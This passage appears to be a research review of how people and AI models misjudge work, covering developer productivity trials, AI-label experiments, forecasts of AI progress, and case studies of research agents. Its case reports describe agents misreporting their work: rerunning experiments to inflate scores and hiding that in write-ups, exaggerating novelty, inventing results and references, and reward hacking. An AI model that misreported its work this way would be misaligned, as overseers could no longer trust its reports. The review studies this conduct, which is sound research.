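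### Experts choosing between two ideas

Wen and colleagues tested their trained model on 45 harder pairs of ideas and gave the same pairs to 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing. The researchers took about nine minutes to pick the likely winner of each pair.

A majority vote of the five researchers was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with the model's 64.4%. The best researcher in each topic had a combined accuracy of 60.0%, but that figure is biased upward because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to identify the best researchers.

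With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could easily be as low as 35% or as high as 63%. They also had no strong shared view of which ideas would work. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The experts often favored the more mathematically complex method even when it had lost.

As with the models, asking the experts to choose between two ideas tests their skill, not whether they lean towards predicting success. Most of the ideas they judged also came from other people rather than AI.

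### Developers' estimates of how much AI helped

People can also be wrong about how much AI has helped with their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a trial they ran at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

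The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. On average, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, a developer expected to need 76 minutes, later believed it had taken 80, and needed 119.

Outside experts made worse predictions. The 34 economists surveyed for the trial expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts expected 38%. The measured slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the predicted speedups.

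The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take, can't easily explain that mistake, because it should have shortened both sets of forecasts.

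The developers still believed at the end that AI had sped them up, even though they had recorded their own times. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they could not see the difference directly. Some also reported that using AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster.

The estimates of speedup are only weak evidence about how people grade finished work. A developer could judge every piece of AI-written code correctly and still be wrong about the total time spent prompting, waiting and making corrections. The developers in the trial were fairly critical of the AI's work, accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The results are more direct evidence about how people decide whether to give AI a task. Because the developers were free to work without AI, Becker and colleagues think that excessive optimism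 about it contributed to the slowdown.

### METR's later results

The slowdown may not apply to newer tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder too. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for an agent, also found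 it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, since the missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected AI to help most. Developers' beliefs about AI were badly wrong in the first trial, but this argument only requires them to know roughly where AI helps more, even if they exaggerate how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by the blogger TFD, gives some support for this. AI cut the time by 6% over all tasks, and by 12% on those where developers had predicted a large saving.

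METR is now considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials that give every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it might discourage even more of them from joining.

Surveys still produce large estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. For March 2025, during the first trial, the median estimate of value was 1.3 times. The trial doesn't directly contradict that estimate, which came from different people and measured value rather than time.

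Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to estimate more accurately, or they may have overcorrected.

### The same work with a different label

Experiments with labels mostly find that people rate work lower when they are told AI produced it. *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, notes that much of the earlier research compared different works by people and by AI, so differences in ratings might come from the works themselves. Showing everyone the same work and changing only the stated author avoids this problem.

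*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews several experiments on AI labels. In one, 565 people saw identical paintings and gave lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning to those labelled as AI-generated. In another, readers preferred news articles that they believed a person had written, although the computer-written versions scored higher for credibility when nobody knew the source. In a set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing AI use reduced trust.

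One possible reason for the penalty is that people often take effort as a sign of quality, and an AI label may suggest that the work took only seconds (*Know Your Author*, 2026). The penalty also seems to depend on uncertainty about where work comes from. It appears when people believe that only some of the material in front of them is AI-made, so it might be smaller in a team where agents write all the code.

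Most of these experiments measured taste or trust, and people may react differently when they can check whether something works. They also didn't compare ratings with an independent outcome, so they show that the label changed people's ratings but not which rating was more accurate. If reviewers gave an unlabelled idea 6 for effectiveness and it later scored 4, a label that lowered their rating to 5 would make them more accurate. A reviewer who can't check everything and knows that most work from a source fails can also reasonably treat the source as evidence.

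Some model reviewers penalise AI work too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), models rated research papers that were identical except for a statement about AI use. Every model gave a lower rating when the statement said that an AI agent had done all the work, but the models showed no clear penalty when it said that AI had only assisted. The study argues that the lower ratings are unfair, since the content was the same, and that they would discourage honest disclosure.

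People may not penalize good AI work that is unlabeled, because they assume a person made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the artworks they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. If the same is true of research or code, suspicion of AI will protect people least from the work that looks most convincing.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have usually been too pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) made predictions on topics including AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of their forecasts with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the subject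 experts 8.6%. Across four AI results, including this one, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

The four results are not really independent, because better language models helped with all of them. The forecasters were not pessimistic about every technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

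Earlier contests had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of benchmark scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores, superforecasters by more. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

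More recent forecasts have gone out of date quickly. In April and May 2026, a panel predicted the length of the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length was measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

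The wording of a question can make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. In 2025, the same panel gave a median chance of about 20% that by 2030 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of them. But the question also required the institute that awards the prize to accept the solution, which it can do no sooner than two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland gives a 40% chance for 2030 but only 2% for 2027, largely because of that rule.

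People do not always underestimate AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
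| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |

These forecasts were much closer, and the one for software was too high. But most of the forecasters had heard about the survey from a group that follows AI progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion.

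People who run AI companies seem to be slightly too optimistic about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. But what company leaders predicted for the next six months typically took between six and 18 months.

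### Why people lean in different directions

The forecasters and the reviewers of research ideas were judging different things. The forecasters were predicting benchmark records, the best results that any system achieves, often after many companies have tried, while a reviewer usually sees one ordinary attempt. The same person can therefore underestimate next year's best AI system and still overestimate a patch that a current system has just written.

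Forecasters also have to predict the performance of systems that keep improving. If they rely on what earlier systems could do, their estimates will be too low whenever progress speeds up. The reviewers of research ideas instead judged fixed, detailed proposals without seeing results, and they seem to have assumed the ideas would succeed. A polished proposal makes that assumption easy, and training models on human approval may make their work more convincing without making it more correct.

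Knowing the source probably matters too. Si and colleagues' reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI and were too generous to them, whereas people in the labelling experiments were harsher on work they believed came from AI. Hiding the source might remove a prejudice against AI work but make reviewers more likely to overrate work that only looks good. However, the experiments also differed in the kind of work and in what people were judging. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly label AI-written proposals as human or AI work, ask experts for the probability that each will succeed, and then carry them all out.

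## Case reports: agents that carried out whole research projects

Agents that carry out whole research projects often overstate their success in their write-ups, but graders don't always believe them. In the most detailed reports, human and AI reviewers both rejected most of the agents' papers. Graders approved failing work mainly when they relied on the agent's own account instead of checking its code and logs.

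An agent overstates its results if it claims more than its evidence supports. This is a separate error from over-approval, in which a grader passes work that fails. An agent may describe its results as a success even after judging them to be poor. A grader with no bias towards approval may pass bad work because the agent gave it false numbers.

### Why researchers study whole projects

Most tests of AI research ability give an agent a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. Agents can do well at this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on public safety benchmarks. But a researcher with an open question also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and notice when an approach has failed. Each of these requires judging whether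 some piece of work will succeed. Someone who reads the agent's notes, code and logs can often tell which judgment went wrong, but a final score doesn't show this.

Some developers instead submit agents' papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give two reasons to distrust the results. First, reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, their decisions implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Second, developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

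Close reading can take an expert days, so the samples are tiny. If a grader correctly rejects two failed projects, we still know little about its error rate, because a grader that passes half of all failing work would reject both a quarter of the time. Human graders usually know that an AI did the work, which lowered ratings in most labelling experiments. The models also change quickly. Before the research group Epoch AI had finished writing up one of these tests, companies had released newer models that had probably seen the answer in training.

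### Claims that went beyond the results

That test is InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, with no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments and analyse the results.

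On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times, the part of the method within the task's scope achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have produced even that part by copying methods it already knew. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) found that Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is no real improvement.

When they couldn't make progress, both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. The best of several runs will look like an improvement even if the method does nothing, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

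The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention them at all.

The agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The agents misled by leaving out that a method was unhelpful, already known, or both.

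This is strong evidence of overstatement but weak evidence of optimism. An agent may have judged its method quite accurately and still reported a success based on a score inflated by reruns. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. The researchers did not overrate the work, because they checked the results and threw out the false gains.

That checking takes a lot of time, however, which limits how much time agents can save. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, applies Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If checking takes a quarter of a project's time, doing everything else a hundred times faster makes the project less than four times as fast.

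The two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised details of SDPO, so they no longer had to invent anything. They did better but still fell short of the original paper's score. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention that its method came from earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and then presented as its main innovation a change that contributed little to its score. Fable 5 also fell short of the original paper's score when the researchers gave it the text of the SDPO paper.

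All four models exaggerated the novelty of their work, though on a single task. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because it is a published success and most human attempts to beat the same baseline would probably fall short of it too.

Epoch AI found other errors of judgment when it tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standard they apply to colleagues. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because people would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a computation limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This overstatement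 may have come from a mistake about its own experiment.

A November follow-up on newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

This preference is a grading error by the models. In Kaddour and colleagues' small test, by contrast, models did not favour their own patches. The error might come from a bias towards the model's own style, or from a failure to detect what makes the human version better. Either could lead an agent to choose its own draft over a better one by a person. But like the earlier experiments with pairs of ideas, this comparison doesn't show whether the models would have approved their own work.

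### Agents whose own reviewers kept rejecting their work

Kirgis and colleagues provide the best counter-evidence to the idea that models approve whatever they are given. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. They used two NeurIPS submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other on detecting when a model trained on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

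An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model and a separate budget for GPUs. It did all the engineering without help, including fixing broken GPU servers and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors gave the agent's paper on personas 2 out of 6 overall, a "Reject", and its paper on tables 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was hard to understand.

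While working, each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the document and the conference's review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, even after many rounds of revision. It gave the paper on tables a "Weak Reject" in all ten rounds.

These rejections may not reflect good judgment. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. They would have needed some good papers to estimate the reviewer's true-positive rate. The AI reviews were also milder than the experts', since "Weak Reject" is one step above "Reject" and two above "Strong Reject". The reviewer gave the right verdict but somewhat overrated the papers. Kirgis and colleagues think that better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change course.

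A project can fail even if its grader is always right, because a correct rejection doesn't repair the work. The AI reviewer had raised many of the experts' main objections. For example, the agent working on tables tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. An expert called this "a huge leap", and the AI reviewer had also pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not show this. But the reviewer listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

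The agents had also abandoned their most ambitious ideas long before the final reviews. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. David Africa, one of the experts, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a new one in the 110 hours left before its original deadline. Both agents finished with more than half their money for model calls unspent.

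If anything, the agents seem to have been too pessimistic in these early decisions. The experts thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. Nobody knows whether the ideas would have worked, but the agent working on tables did overstate its evidence for a negative result, so an overstated conclusion isn't always a claim of success.

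The agents could use three other AI reviewing services. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were much more critical. Both agents gave the favourable reviews too much weight and cited them in their final reports. The optimizer's curse applies here too, since the most lenient of several graders is probably too generous.

Unlike Epoch AI's researchers, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with more appealing claims and dropped them when experiments failed. Subagents, the models to which the main agent delegated work, misreported or invented results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five cases. The different tasks may explain part of the contrast with InnovationEval, which told agents to beat a score, whereas an agent writing a paper could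 report a negative result and still complete its task.

The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. This probably doesn't explain the rejections, since an AI reviewer that saw only the document found many of the same faults. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they have released the expert reviews for others to check. They also repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That agent failed in similar ways, and its AI reviewer also rejected its drafts.

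People's forecasts before the experiment were not especially optimistic either. Twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "Weak Accept", which is consistent with two failures. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Seven of 11 expected the agents to select favourable results, but the researchers found no sign of this.

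### Reviewing the manuscript alone or with its code and logs

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample of 117 papers. Three agents wrote three papers each in 13 fields of computer science. In the set-up, called ResearchArena, the agents received only short guidelines and did everything from choosing an idea to revising the paper.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had been lenient in the shadow evaluations, scored every paper from 0 to 10 based on the manuscript alone. Papers by the best agent, Claude Code, averaged 5.45, while 200 human submissions to the ICLR conference averaged 5.42 from the same reviewer, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. On this evidence, Claude Code's papers were about as good as a typical human submission.

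The three agents, now with access to the code and logs, then reviewed every paper. They gave lower average scores to all three authors, and almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers and logs and concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

| Author | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Results or settings did not match the code and logs | Invented or incorrect references | Too few experiments |
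|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The code and logs may not explain the whole fall in scores, because the later reviews also came from different reviewers with different instructions. No human papers went through the same inspection, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. Scores fell least for Codex, which had the fewest mismatches, but they fell no more for Kimi Code than for Claude Code, even though Kimi Code had far more mismatches.

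Comparing fields gives better evidence because each comparison uses only one kind of reviewer. Kimi Code's papers in fields that need GPUs scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, but 0.50 points lower when the reviewers saw the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues think agents can write more polished papers in popular fields such as computer vision, where the experiments are also harder to run correctly. More of those experiments were incomplete or produced numbers that didn't match the paper. Someone who read only the manuscript would not see these problems.

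The average scores also make the manuscript reviewer seem easier to fool than it was. The reviewer didn't give verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and classed each as an acceptance or a rejection. By this count, it accepted 76% of the human papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. Since ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, the reviewer would accept about 60% of human submissions overall, so it was lenient. But it accepted only 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's, or about 23 of the 117 AI papers.

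If none of the agents' papers deserved acceptance, the manuscript reviewer's false-positive rate on them was about 20%, compared with 52% on rejected human papers. Many of the papers that ICLR rejects come close to acceptance, and the agents' papers were probably easier to reject, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the reviewer was biased against AI work. Whether the agents' papers badly fooled the reviewer depends heavily on whether one looks at its scores or its verdicts.

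Graders could not have detected some of the faults from the manuscript alone. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. A stricter prompt wouldn't help a grader catch these, and even a perfectly neutral grader could approve such a paper because of its false claims.

Other faults were visible in the manuscript, such as testing an idea on one small dataset or with a single random seed. Codex often described its own papers as pilot studies. A grader that approves such a paper has either set the bar too low or missed a visible problem. Both forms of AI review also gave papers credit for honestly reporting negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength.

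Misreporting seems to be rarer in everyday coding. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. However, Zhang counted only severe cases, while ResearchArena counted any mismatch between a paper's numbers or settings and the code and logs.

### A grader that relied on the author's report

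In another set of projects, one agent's overstatement directly led another to approve work too readily. For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to handle stages such as generating ideas, planning experiments and evaluating results. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three of the four projects failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference accepted.

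The models repeatedly reported success when experiments had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluating agent, which relied on reports written during the experiments rather than the raw logs. These reports emphasised positive signs and passed over fundamental problems, so the evaluator did too.

They recommend grading from raw logs and original data, but they didn't run a controlled test of how much this helps. It may not be enough, because a grader also has to understand the logs. Advani's experiment on shorter tasks also suggests this, since most judges improved only slightly when they no longer saw the agent's closing message.

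Misleading reports don't explain several of the system's mistakes. In two cases, it had the information it needed and still expected the work to succeed. It recommended one approach as feasible within six hours on a single GPU when the computation was far too large, even though experts had raised concerns about how much computation it would need. It also went ahead and tested a hypothesis although the baseline method was performing 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless. The four ideas had also passed a series of AI reviews and a check with researchers whose papers had inspired them. The three failures don't prove that these early judgments were too optimistic, because the agents often replaced the planned method with a simpler one when they ran into trouble.

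The successful project showed why a proposed way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) can fail. Its paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers gave it 4, a borderline acceptance. The third gave it 6, a strong acceptance, and found no significant weaknesses, although the others criticised its narrow scope.

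Most of the AI reviewers agreed with the human, but they had not seen the agents' unedited work. While writing, Claude Code had described work as "the first ever paper" in its area, regardless of the results. Before the reviewers read the paper, people edited it with Claude Code in two rounds, improving its flow and toning down its claims.

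## Experiments on the causes of optimistic grading

Experiments have shown that post-training can raise or lower a model's probabilities, and that a plausible explanation can change a model's verdict even when the answer stays the same. Nobody has shown that models learn optimism from journals that mostly publish successes, though many people suspect it, and the closest tests found estimates that were too low. Psychologists have documented two further effects in people, the planning fallacy and the prevalence effect, which bias judgments in opposite directions when success is rare.

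### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios for their benchmark, OptimismBench. In one, a student prepares for an exam, and in another, a clothing shop considers selling online. They asked 16 models from eight companies for the chances of success and failure, and calculated their signed measure, which they call skew:

skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

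The term in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. For the startup given a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, the implied chance is 85%, so it scores −15.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average skew, which Cho and Koshiyama classify as optimistic. These models ranged from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

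These labels are doubtful because a model that answers both questions with high numbers will look optimistic. The table uses average answers from a smaller pilot with six of the models. The last column divides the success estimate by the sum of the two estimates.

| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Success as share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
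| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, but both rated failure slightly more likely than success, and the ratio between the two ratings was almost the same for each model. Haiku just gave higher ratings to both outcomes.

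A habit of giving high numbers could still make a grader too generous, since people usually ask whether work will succeed. One could cancel this effect by also asking for the chance that the work will fail, subtracting that from 100%, and averaging the result with the direct estimate of success. For GPT-5.4-mini, this would lower the average estimate from 57.3% to 50.8%.

### A stated base rate and a warning

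Cho and Koshiyama also asked 15 questions whose answers were stated or easy to calculate, such as a student's chance of getting into a university that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model's skew on these was zero.

This shows that the models can answer opposite questions consistently when given the base rate. It doesn't show that stating the base rate cures optimism, because the models could repeat the number or subtract it from 100. Someone grading a proposal also has to decide how far its details justify moving away from the base rate. A better test would supply the base rate and a detailed proposal, then check the estimates against outcomes.

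*Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave models the success rates of other AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks and had them estimate a missing rate. The two frontier models' calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. So models can make good use of a record of similar cases, at least when predicting an overall success rate, which is a different task from judging which individual attempts succeeded.

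Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this, but the warning had only a small effect. The model's average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, and they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of its +10.0 skew. But a change in the average estimate is not the same as a change in skew. If the model had lowered its success estimates and raised its failure estimates by the same amount, which seems to be what they asked for, its skew would not have changed. They tried the warning on only one model.

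The bigger limits are that Cho and Koshiyama invented the scenarios, so there are no outcomes to check the answers against, and that none involves grading AI work. The results don't seem to carry over well to research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had a negative skew but passed 72% of the unsound proposals in Ho and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-5.4 had a skew of +10.0 and passed only 35% of them. Changing the question can also reverse the sign of the skew. In a pilot, six of seven models, including GPT-5.4 at −37.4, had a negative skew when asked how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting.

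### Training on approval

Post-training often rewards answers that people or other models approve of. If these judges prefer encouraging answers, the model being trained could learn to be encouraging about work that will fail. Cho and Koshiyama tested part of this idea by comparing 11 models before and after post-training.

| Model family | Pairs compared | Skew before | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
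| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training raised skew in every Llama model and lowered it in every Qwen model. The versions compared before and after post-training share the same earlier training, so this is good evidence that post-training can change how high a model's probabilities are. The Qwen results are also evidence that post-training doesn't always make models optimistic.

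The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval, which is only one part of post-training. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's on truthfulness. The five Qwen models probably had similar post-training, so they are weaker evidence than five independent tests. Some of the untrained models also had trouble with the answer format, and the Mistral one gave a usable answer only 11% of the time.

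A related explanation is that models flatter the user. Cho and Koshiyama rule this out because changing a scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" moved the results by less than two points. That conclusion seems too strong, because in none of these versions had the user written the work or shown any wish for good news. Models might also simply favour their own work, but Kaddour and colleagues did not find this in a small test with patches.

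### Training text that records more successes than failures

Scientists publish successes more often than failures, so a model trained on their papers might predict that most experiments will work. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the result.

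*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates that published papers overstate psychology's success rate by 56 percentage points, the difference between the roughly 92% of hypotheses that papers present as successful and a replication rate of 36%. It also argues that AI research systems could more than double such distortions as they search for papers, summarise them and judge the results. This is a conjecture, because the figure is the product of three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2).

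Models seem biased against proposing that an effect is absent. Bao and colleagues found that human authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Models did not consistently propose more of these hypotheses before post-training than after it, which suggests that the bias comes from the training text. But a model that rarely proposes negative results might still judge correctly how likely a given effect is.

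Psychology experiments also produce too many effects when models play the participants. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that the simulated effects are often larger than the human ones, and sometimes significant where the original study found no significant effect. Publication bias could cause this, but so could simulated participants varying less than real people do.

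Cho and Koshiyama's comparison provides weak evidence against the theory that a surplus of successes in the training text makes models optimistic. Before post-training, six of the 11 models skewed positive and five skewed negative. If the surplus made models optimistic in general, more of them should have skewed positive. However, most of the scenarios were about everyday life and business, and the bias might be limited to science.

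*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a test on past clinical trials (Experiment 1) that would check the theory directly on science, but nobody appears to have run it. In the closest study, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The models' average estimates ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, but 75.4% of the trials were completed, so all four models were too pessimistic, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

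A completed trial can still find that a drug doesn't work, so these were not estimates of success. The models also recognized many of the trials from the design alone, supplying the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them. Their recall of outcomes was often too pessimistic. Of the trials that each model recalled as stopped early, 30% to 53% had been completed. Because most trials were completed, even unbiased random error would tend to make the average estimate too low.

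Fezzi also found that a trial's registry entry can reveal whether the trial was completed, which would bias Experiment 1. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is usually lower for trials that stopped early. The ratio of the two numbers alone predicted completion with an AUROC of 0.755. A fair test would have to use the registry entry as it stood when the trial began.

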